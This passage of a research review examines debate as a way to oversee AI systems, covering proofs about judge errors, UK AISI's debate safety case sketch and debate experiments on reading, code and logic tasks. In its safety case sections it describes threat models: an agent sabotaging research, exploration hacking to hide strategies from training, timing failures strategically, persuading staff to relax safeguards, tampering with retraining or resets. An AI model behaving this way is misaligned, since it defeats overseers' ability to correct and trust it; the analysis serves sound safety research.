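One kind of proof allows for a judge's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who questions a single AI system, with no opposing debater, and rejects its claim as soon as a check fails. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.8, counting passes caused by the person's mistakes, and a true claim passes with probability at least 0.98. After 14 checks, the person accepts a false claim at most 4.4% of the time and a true one at least 75% of the time. More checks would catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

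The proof takes the two probabilities as given, and they must hold however the AI system replies. For some tasks, the structure of the problem helps determine them. If a conference schedule breaks at least one of its J requirements, checking one requirement at random will reveal a failure with probability at least 1/J, provided the checker makes no mistake. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a skilled debater can mislead a person about policy or science.

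### Learning from the judge's verdicts

The theorems so far apply either to debaters who already know how the judge decides or to an equilibrium that training is expected to reach. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how many mistakes debaters make while they are still learning. Each round of their model starts with a new question. One debater proposes an answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. They see only the verdict on the arguments they chose to make, never the correct answer.

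Training each debater to win does not reliably produce correct answers in this setting. Lechner and colleagues construct a case with a single question and two possible arguments. One argument proves the correct answer, while the other lets the opponent choose the verdict. If the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the useless argument, and the opponent chooses a verdict in its favor, the judge approves the wrong answer and the first debater never learns to correct it. This happens with probability one quarter, so the expected number of mistakes is at least a quarter of the number of rounds.

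An opponent trained to win in the worst case has no reason to prefer objecting. A debater facing a perfect argument loses whatever it says, so every strategy has the same worst-case score. Lechner and colleagues fix this by ignoring the rounds an opponent could not have won, which reduces the expected number of mistakes in the same case to at most 1.5. The fix does not work for every problem. In another problem they describe, debaters with the corrected goal can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake.

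For cooperating debaters, the debate learning dimension d is the most mistakes that the best deterministic learner can be forced to make when the judge is always right. If the judge can give a wrong verdict in up to k rounds, then for every d there are problems on which any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to dk. A suitable randomised strategy provably makes at most 16dk mistakes on average on any problem of dimension d.

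If d = 5 and the judge gets k = 100 of 10,000 rounds wrong, the debaters make about 500 mistakes, ignoring constants. The judge's error rate is 1%, but the system's is 5%. The upper limit of 16dk is 8,000 mistakes, so the proof guarantees only that the system is right in at least a fifth of rounds.

Wrong labels do much less damage in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each question after answering it. If k labels are wrong, the best methods make at most about k + √(kL) + L mistakes, again ignoring constants, where L measures the difficulty of the problem. With L = 5 and k = 100, that is about 127 mistakes over 10,000 rounds, an error rate of 1.3%. More training does not close the gap. Over a million rounds with the same 1% of wrong labels, the online learner's error rate falls to about 1.02%, while the debaters' error rate stays near 5% on the hard problems that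 Lechner and colleagues construct.

Nobody has shown that the questions developers care about resemble those constructed problems. But the result rules out a general argument that a judge who is right 99% of the time will produce a system that is right about 99% of the time. It also holds when debaters try to help each other find the truth, so a lack of good will can't explain the extra mistakes.

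### Proofs and more capable systems

A theorem about debate applies to any AI system that meets its assumptions, however capable the system is. Experiments on current models cannot provide that guarantee. But the assumptions concern particular debaters, arguments and judges, so someone has to show that they hold for each new system.

Not all of these assumptions become harder to meet as systems become more capable. The proof for doubly-efficient debate allows the dishonest debater unlimited computing power, so it still holds if that debater becomes more capable. In prover-estimator debate, the computing power Bob needs is relative to Alice's, and a developer who trains both from the same model can let them improve together.

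Other assumptions become harder to meet as systems become more capable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that very powerful systems may reach answers through computations that no argument of manageable length could justify to a person. The guarantee of doubly-efficient debate does not cover those answers. The judge's blind spots also matter more, even if they stay the same, because stronger debaters will be better at finding them. Models trained against a fixed judge have already learned to exploit its errors.

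Checking an assumption can also require the large samples that a proof seemed to make unnecessary. The numerical example for prover-estimator debate requires Alice to know the answers to all her subclaims on all but one in about two million questions. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about six million questions without a failure, and the developer would need another way to know that her answers were right.

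## What error rate a safety argument would need

The acceptable error rate depends on the harm the remaining errors could cause. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers work this out as part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the usual process, in which engineers identify the hazards, assess and control the risk from each one, and set an acceptable level of risk. That level is a fixed limit, so a safety case needs an absolute claim.

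Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, call their debate safety case a sketch because many of its details depend on future research. In their scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research in an offline datacentre. The agent receives a question, spends perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

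The sketch deals mainly with sabotage. The agent might fake data, run misleading experiments or put false claims and faulty code into its paper. An escape by the agent, or malicious code that attacks the company's other computers, would need its own argument.

### The four claims and their evidence

To show that sabotage will not succeed, a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
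2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not rise above ε, which is somewhat larger than ε′.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

A mistake here is any incorrect answer or action by the system, deliberate or not. Buhl and colleagues do not give ε or ε′ a value.

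**Reaching equilibrium.** A proof could show that a suitable pair of debaters exists. To show that training has converged, the developer would point to shrinking gains from further training and check that the outputs look reasonable. It is harder to show that it has converged to a suitable pair. Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence: algorithms can quickly solve games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. That result assumes that every strategy fits in a table, which is not true for two language models.

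Buhl and colleagues think the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn high rewards, so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. They call this choice of main obstacle "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box for it blank.

Ruling out exploration hacking would require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get one, but they list some ideas, such as freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

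In the online discussion of the version that UK AISI posted, one critic argued that this step contains most of the difficulty of alignment. Suppose a model knows a password that people could check but that trial and error would never uncover. A guarantee for such cases would require extracting everything the model knows that people can verify, which the critic considers almost as hard as aligning the model. The critic also expects more training to keep improving the debaters, so that a developer could not tell when they were good enough. The password is an extreme case, and the critic accepts that developers could handle some kinds of exploration hacking at some levels of capability, but a safety case would have to specify which kinds and which levels.

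Nobody can check the system's answers to the questions that matter, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary computation, M. It writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every path through them. M would take far too long to run. They plan to prove that debate at equilibrium gives nearly the same answers as M, and then to argue that M's answers are mostly true.

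The sketch appeared in May 2025, before the proof. Irving, who worked on both the sketch and prover-estimator debate, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution and that nobody could prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for superintelligent systems. The corrected proof for prover-estimator debate, published the following month, still requires stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues also leave the evidence box for stability blank.

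M's answers could also be wrong. A debater might use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another sense elsewhere. The simulated judge sees only the final subclaim on each path, so even M could miss the change in meaning. The simulation might also misrepresent human judgement, perhaps deliberately, and the people it imitates make mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about systematic mistakes by the judge, and suggest measuring them in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but the results may not hold for other subjects. Where there are no known answers, researchers can only check whether verdicts look reasonable and are free of familiar biases. Buhl and colleagues also note that it is hard to know what level of systematic error would be "low enough". The safety case therefore depends on an absolute limit on error for the judge as well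 as for the system, and nobody has worked out either number.

### Low stakes and continued training

A model's error rate can rise after training because it meets new kinds of task, or because it behaved well only while it was in training. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the model during deployment. Debates would evaluate every answer and action, and the company would retrain the model at regular intervals. As evidence, the company would show that it retrains often enough and updates every copy of the model.

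Retraining comes too late if a few errors can do serious damage first. The method therefore requires a low-stakes setting, which Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, defines as one where "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In his formal version, ρ is the largest difference a single decision can make, k is the number of decisions made before retraining can take effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. When the number of decisions quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves.

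This assumes a perfect training objective and relies on a theorem about convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, though Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly.

Buhl and colleagues put the total loss over T decisions at around ρk√T + ρε′T, where the first term comes from adapting to new tasks and the second from debate's own mistakes, which occur at rate ε′. If k = 1 and ε′ = 1%, and we ignore constants, each term contributes 100ρ after 10,000 decisions. After a million decisions, adaptation contributes 1,000ρ and debate's mistakes contribute 10,000ρ. Continued training can keep the error rate from drifting upwards, but it cannot remove the errors that debate fails to catch, which account for most of the loss in a long deployment.

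A low-stakes setting can be dangerous. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great harm there if people did not understand the steps.

### From an error rate to a chance of harm

Buhl and colleagues use Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. They would estimate Z by threat modelling, which means working through the ways an attack could succeed. They also try to make Z larger by having a version of the model, trained as a checker, debate the agent's paper several times before anyone uses it. The company discards the paper unless it passes every debate.

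The developer then has to show that the agent will not take Z bad actions in a single run. Buhl and colleagues cannot tell which errors the judge will miss or how harmful those errors will be, so they assume every error is as harmful as possible. They say the rest is a straightforward calculation from the error rate, the number of actions and Z.

Take an invented case in which the agent performs 200 actions per run and Z is 10. If each action is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of ten or more errors is

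P(X ≥ 10) = 1 − Σ C(200, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to 9,

where X is the number of errors and C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i actions out of 200.

| Error rate ε | Average errors per run | Chance of ten or more errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2 | about 1 in 25,000 |
| 2% | 4 | about 1 in 130 |
| 5% | 10 | 55% |
| 10% | 20 | 99.6% |

At a 1% error rate, the company could do two runs a day for a year with about a 3% chance that any of them would contain ten or more errors. At 5%, it should expect ten or more errors in over half of all runs.

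The result depends just as heavily on Z, the number of bad actions needed to cause harm. If the agent found a way to do the same damage with five bad actions, the chance of harm at ε = 1% would rise from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 20. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen because continued training may make the system more capable during deployment. In a high-stakes setting, where one bad action is enough, a 1% error rate gives an 87% chance of harm in each run.

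### When errors are not independent

Errors often have a common cause. Suppose the agent misunderstands the task in one run out of 20 and gets 40 of its 200 actions wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 19 runs. Its error rate is still 1%, with an average of two errors per run. But one run in 20 now contains at least ten errors, more than a thousand times as many runs as if errors were independent.

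Training may produce this kind of clustering. In a Cognitive Revolution interview, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026), Irving explained that developers train away the bad behaviour they see, but their methods cover only part of the problem. The failures that remain are the ones those methods miss, so they tend to be correlated even if they weren't initially.

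A system that chose when to fail could do still more damage. With ε = 1%, it could make ten errors in one run out of five and none in the others, so 20% of runs would end in serious harm. With ε = 5%, it could make ten errors in every run. In general, a system that performs n actions per run can make Z errors in a fraction nε/Z of runs, or in every run if nε ≥ Z.

For this worst case to fall to 1 in 25,000, ε would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500,000. By the rule of three, showing an error rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million trials without an error. Even those trials would prove little if the system could tell them apart from real work. A system with that error rate is right 99.9998% of the time, which engineers would call five nines. Irving does not expect current safety methods to provide "a lot of nines", and he doubts that theory will add many.

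The 1% limit is an average over many tasks, so a single run can exceed it. If the limit applied within every run, no run could contain more than two errors, and the agent could never reach ten. Buhl and colleagues try to keep errors from building up across runs by resetting the datacentre each time. They note that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

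In the online discussion, a co-author of the sketch agreed that its weakest part is the claim that the setting can tolerate errors. The company might not keep to the planned safeguards, for example because the agent persuades staff to relax them, or the agent might tamper with its own retraining. The co-author called this part a rough stopgap, since the team hopes eventually to cover high-stakes settings, which would need a quite different argument.

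### Asymptotic guarantees

The argument that equilibrium implies a low error rate is an asymptotic guarantee. UK AISI's alignment team uses the term for a proof that a system will meet some specification if a process has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The developer then needs separate evidence that the process has converged.

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) presents asymptotic guarantees as a middle option between testing and full verification. Tests cannot cover every situation in advance, and tests on current models may reveal too little about later ones. Full verification would mean proving that a particular model behaves safely on every possible input, which may be too hard. An asymptotic guarantee concerns the training game instead of the finished model, so it may be feasible to prove.

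This approach also partly answers a criticism by Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering. They object that AI safety cases tend to rely on a developer's failure to find problems in a finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A debate safety case at least draws its main evidence from how the developer trained the system.

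An asymptotic guarantee can't be used to tell when a real training run has had enough resources, and it permits some failures. UK AISI's alignment team expects a typical guarantee to give a success rate of 1 − ε, with ε much smaller than 1. Standard learning theory treats the failures as randomly distributed, but the team warns that a sufficiently advanced model "could strategically control the failures". The share of failures would stay the same, so the guarantee would still hold, but a small ε would no longer imply a small chance of harm.

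UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* likewise cautions that continued training "only works on average", so individual outputs could still be dishonest. It suggests averaging over many outputs rather than depending on any single one. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the system could propose many candidate actions, which debate could screen before any are carried out. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when judging the most harmful actions, which would leave mostly minor errors uncaught. They are far from confident in either idea and conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

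### What relative results can contribute

A relative result can help a developer choose a protocol. Buhl and colleagues built their sketch around prover-estimator debate but expect its structure to suit other protocols. That would let a developer switch to a better protocol and keep most of the argument. For example, they hope someone will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination, which penalises debaters who change the meaning of a word between subclaims. Comparing judges' accuracy with and without cross-examination would be a good test of this idea, even if it showed little about accuracy in real use.

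Relative results can also be partial evidence that debate rewards correct answers. The claim that having an opponent makes lying a losing strategy is more plausible if judges are consistently more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single consultant, and hard to defend if they are no more accurate.

Neither finding provides a value for ε. Suppose an experiment shows that systems trained with protocol A make half as many errors as those trained with protocol B. In the invented case with 200 independent actions, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% lowers the chance of serious harm from 99.6% to 55%, still a risk no company should accept. Cutting it from 2% to 1% lowers the chance from 1 in 130 to 1 in 25,000. The relative result is the same in both cases. To know which case applies, the developer would need B's error rate on the research questions the agent will face, and nobody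 has an answer key for those.

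## Experiments in which the judge cannot read the source text

Questions about a long story suit debate experiments well because the experimenter has an answer key, the debaters can read the story, and a judge who hasn't read it can do little more than guess. Debate experiments on one such reading test between 2022 and 2024 produced the first positive results for debate on a realistic task.

The test comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Most of its passages are science fiction stories, and they average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). People who had read a whole passage wrote multiple-choice questions about it. Five others tried each question with only 45 seconds to skim or search the text. The questions that most of them got wrong make up the "hard" half of the test. Debate experiments usually keep only two of the four options, the right answer and the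 most tempting wrong one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

When Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions to new readers with unlimited time, their majority answer matched the answer key on 93.5% of the questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. If careful readers disagree with the key that often, the test can't show that a judge errs on only 1% of questions. Later experimenters reduced the problem by keeping only questions on which all the original untimed readers had agreed.

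### Judges who could skim the story

The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the passages and argue for assigned answers, half of which were wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the text. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds per question and could look at the passage during that time.

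On about half of the questions, judges who saw only the passage were right 68% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw the excerpts and 72% for those who saw the excerpts and the arguments. The pattern was similar on the other questions. The excerpts helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further, and judges who read them were still wrong more than a quarter of the time. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some of them after finding the arguments misleading.

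The two writers on a question had worked independently, so neither had pointed out flaws in the other's case. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Its 16 judges were the better half of a pilot group and had up to five minutes per judgement. Without arguments, they gave the right answer 74.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. With both rounds of argument, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant. Under a scoring rule that rewarded abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

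### Hiding the story

In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal from the passage. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted exact quotations so that judges could recognize invented ones, but debaters could still leave out unfavorable lines. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

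Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points, so debate probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The comparison was also imperfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February but did not introduce consultancy until June, and some participants changed in between. After they allowed for differences between judges, the result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

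The absolute error rate under debate was 16%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 21%. Judges who were at least 95% sure of their answer after a debate were still wrong 12% of the time, so their confidence was not a reliable guide. The two best judges made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates. Even if the researchers had chosen these judges in advance, 36 correct verdicts would only show, with 95% confidence, that their error rate was below about 8%.

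The judges' mistakes help explain why an opponent was useful. Consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence. Better debaters might avoid such mistakes, but they might also be better at defending wrong answers.

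When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less new material than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. Because GPT-4 lied badly, these results make consultancy look safer than it would be with a more capable system.

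### Language models as debaters

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate between language models. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. The model wrote 16 versions of each statement, and another copy that could not see the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge (best-of-16 sampling). Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. As in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants could write twice as much per round as each debater.

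The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, selecting them for their agreement with one another and the quality of their written explanations, without using the answer key. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. Unaided judges were right 60% of the time, but on a separate set of 24 questions, so the comparison of debate with consultancy is more reliable than the comparison with unaided judges.

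GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge. It scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided, compared with 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the unaided score and the score with the story. Debate's lead over consultancy is less impressive than it looks because, according to Michael's 2024 talk, the AI judge chose the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which kept its score close to 50%.

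| Experiment | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate | Change in points | Wrong verdicts with debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Passage and excerpts, no arguments | 73% | 72% | −2 | 28% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Passage and excerpts, no arguments | 75% | 72% | −3 | 21%, plus 7% abstentions |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Consultancy | 74% | 84% | +10 | 16% |
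| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Consultancy | 80% | 78% | −2 | 22% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | Consultancy | 54% | 76% | +22 | 24% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Consultancy | 78% | 88% | +10 | 12% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Unaided judge | 60% | 88% | +28 | 12% |

In the best result in the table, human judges made a little over half as many mistakes with debate as with consultancy, and less than a third as many as unaided judges. But their error rate with debate was still 12%, twelve times the 1% used as an example in the safety calculations above. If about half of the 953 verdicts concerned debates, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 9% to 15%. The true uncertainty is greater, because many of the verdicts concerned the same questions.

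Khan and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the error rate. First, they discarded verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident. The remaining verdicts were right 94% of the time, but about a third of the questions went unanswered. They also tried combining several judges' votes on each question, giving more weight to confident votes, which raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so this method averages out some of the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'.

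An accuracy of 98% on 47 questions amounts to about one mistake. Even if the combined votes had been right on all 47, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would have been about 6%. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 questions, all answered correctly. Khan and colleagues had only 200 questions suitable for human judges, partly because a person could judge only one question per story.

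### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

A judge's accuracy with one pair of debaters is of limited use if later debaters are much more persuasive. Khan and colleagues therefore measured how accuracy changed as debaters improved. They built 20 debaters of varying skill from several language models. Some wrote up to 32 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive, while others revised their arguments after reading criticism. The debaters then competed in a tournament, arguing both sides of 291 questions in each match.

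From the results, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, a measure of skill first used in chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

The GPT-4-Turbo debater from the human experiment had a rating of 141 and a GPT-3.5 debater had a rating of −60, so the formula gives GPT-4-Turbo about a 76% chance of winning. These ratings can be calculated without an answer key, because a win depends only on the judge's choice. A developer could therefore train debaters to be more persuasive on questions nobody can answer. Experiments are needed to show whether that would also make the judge more accurate.

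Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Judges were right more often when the debaters had higher ratings. Greater skill helped debaters on both sides, but helped those with the right answer more. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The researchers suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mainly improved their defence of wrong ones.

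This is the most encouraging relative result of the period because it concerns a trend and not just one pair of debaters. The evidence from human judges is much more limited. They were less accurate with two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60, than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with both weaker debaters, even though those two were further apart in rating than GPT-4-Turbo and the debater rated 79. People and AI judges may find different arguments persuasive.

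An earlier experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), found no strong link between debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy. It tested debaters based on Claude 2 on the same kind of hidden-story questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later found a positive link on QuALITY, using debaters trained to win.

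Choosing the best of 32 arguments is also a fairly weak test of a judge. A trained debater can learn from thousands of verdicts which weaknesses to exploit, and may find tricks that would never appear among 32 samples. The tournament therefore covered only a small part of the range of debating skill that matters for more advanced systems.

### Finding evidence and checking reasoning

Michael and colleagues offer three possible reasons why debate worked in their experiment but not in 2022. Their judges could not see the story, could ask the debaters questions, and could let a debate run as long as they liked. Michael and colleagues made all three changes at once, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

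Later evidence suggests that hiding the story from the judge mattered most. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Their AI judge did best after only one or two rounds. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, much as in the first experiment of 2022. Even so, a judge with no training in the task scored 73.1%, compared with 67.2% for a judge that saw only the question and the two answers. The judges of 2022 had less to gain from the arguments because they could look at the passage themselves, while a judge who knows nothing about a story can learn something from almost any honest account of it.

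Much of debate's benefit on this test seems to come from quotations, which show the judge the few lines of the story it needs. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotation system, leaving only arguments, the AI judge became less accurate because debaters could lie more easily. When they removed the arguments and left only quotations, the judge was more accurate than when it had both. This fits the 2022 finding that judges benefited from excerpts but not from arguments.

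In the experiment with human experts, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though debates revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, against 5.8%). Simply showing the judge more of the story would therefore not have had the same effect. The difference was that in debates, two people with opposing interests chose the lines. This is useful evidence about oversight, because a person supervising an AI system that has read thousands of documents can't read them all, and may depend on a second system to point out what the first left out.

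That benefit depends on being able to verify the evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Even with verification, their AI judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones until they rewrote its instructions. Some knowledge is also hard to quote, such as a pattern that an expert recognises from thousands of examples but cannot prove with any single line.

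Experiments that hide the text also do not test whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but cannot evaluate it. In the main experiment with an AI judge, the judge and debaters were the same model, and the judge lacked only the story. A judge who has a complete mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is valid needs help following the reasoning. The debaters have no hidden passage to quote, and a misleading argument could leave the judge worse off than before.

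Khan and colleagues had begun with tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. On nine of ten standard tests, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone or with simple prompting techniques. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge. The researchers then turned to QuALITY, where debate worked, so their positive result comes from a task they chose after debate had failed on others. They suspected that the judges of the time were too weak to follow the arguments. Later experiments, including those by Elasky and colleagues, returned to tasks without hidden text.

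## Experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem

Khan and colleagues found little benefit from debate on tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Later experiments used more tasks of this kind, with debates about mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and scientific facts. They test more broadly whether debate's advantage extends to judges who lack skill rather than information.

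### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a broad comparison using 128 questions from each of nine existing tests. They gave the judge one right and one wrong answer to each question. Five tests had no accompanying text and covered mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, college subjects and graduate-level science (GPQA). One used images that everyone could see. In the other three, only the debaters could read an accompanying text. These three included QuALITY and a second version of GPQA, whose text was an explanation of each answer.

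Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks, so this relative claim did carry over. But the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. The comparison with direct question answering went less well. When the text was hidden, debate beat an unaided judge for every model except Gemma 7B. On the five tests without a text, the result depended on the judge:

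| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. They also discount Gemini 1.5 Pro, because using a judge as capable as the debaters does not test oversight. For the other two judges, debate had a small benefit or none, and a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when it is the lowest of four. I would be more hesitant than they are to discount Gemma 7B.

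 It had the widest capability gap of the four, and the gap between people and future AI systems may be wider still.

Kenton and colleagues also suggest that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models, because developers tune and select them largely for answering questions directly. Training models to judge might help. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts did not raise accuracy. Judges who reasoned step by step before answering did no better, and sometimes did worse.

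On QuALITY, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of this trend across a range of tasks. On tasks without a hidden text, the debaters differed little in persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed from one debater to another. A judge who can see the whole problem depends less on what the debaters say, so better debaters help less.

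In other experiments, called open consultancy and open debate, the stronger model argued for the answer it had chosen. On the tests without a text, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 84%. In open consultancy, judges were about as easily convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. In open debate, they rejected many more of its wrong choices, but also more of its right ones. Overall, the strongest judge was about as accurate in open debate as in open consultancy, while the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

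### Code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues used newer models in 2026 and found large gains in some cases. Their judge sees a problem and a proposed solution and decides whether the solution is correct. In debate, a critic first states whether it agrees with the solution, and then both sides argue. In the comparison protocol, open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

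The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. In each of five pairings, the debater could solve more of the problems than the judge. The gap was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

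They scored judges by macro-F1. For solutions that are actually correct, the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN the number of correct solutions it rejects. A matching score measures how well the judge identifies wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

| Debater and judge | Task | Wrong verdicts, consultancy | Wrong verdicts, debate | Change in macro-F1, in points (95% interval) |
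| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5% | 12.1% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 19.2% | 8.3% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 30.3% | 19.3% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1% | 16.9% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6% | 22.4% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

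With the larger Qwen pairing, the gain came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong programs. About 26 of every 100 proposed programs were wrong, and the judge accepted 16 of those after consultancy and 9 after debate. Its treatment of correct programs hardly changed. Its F1 score rose from about 0.51 to 0.74 for wrong programs and from 0.88 to 0.92 for correct ones. The average of the two scores rose by 14 points, although accuracy rose by only about 7.

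On all three successful pairings, judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. These false positives fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. For training, this improvement is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct solutions.

Error rates were still high after debate. The three judges accepted about 22% to 47% of the wrong solutions they saw. Of the solutions they accepted, 11% to 24% were wrong, so training on these verdicts would regularly reward mistakes. The lowest error rate in the table, 8.3%, is based on ten mistakes in 120 puzzles, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%.

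### A better critic and a judge who checks

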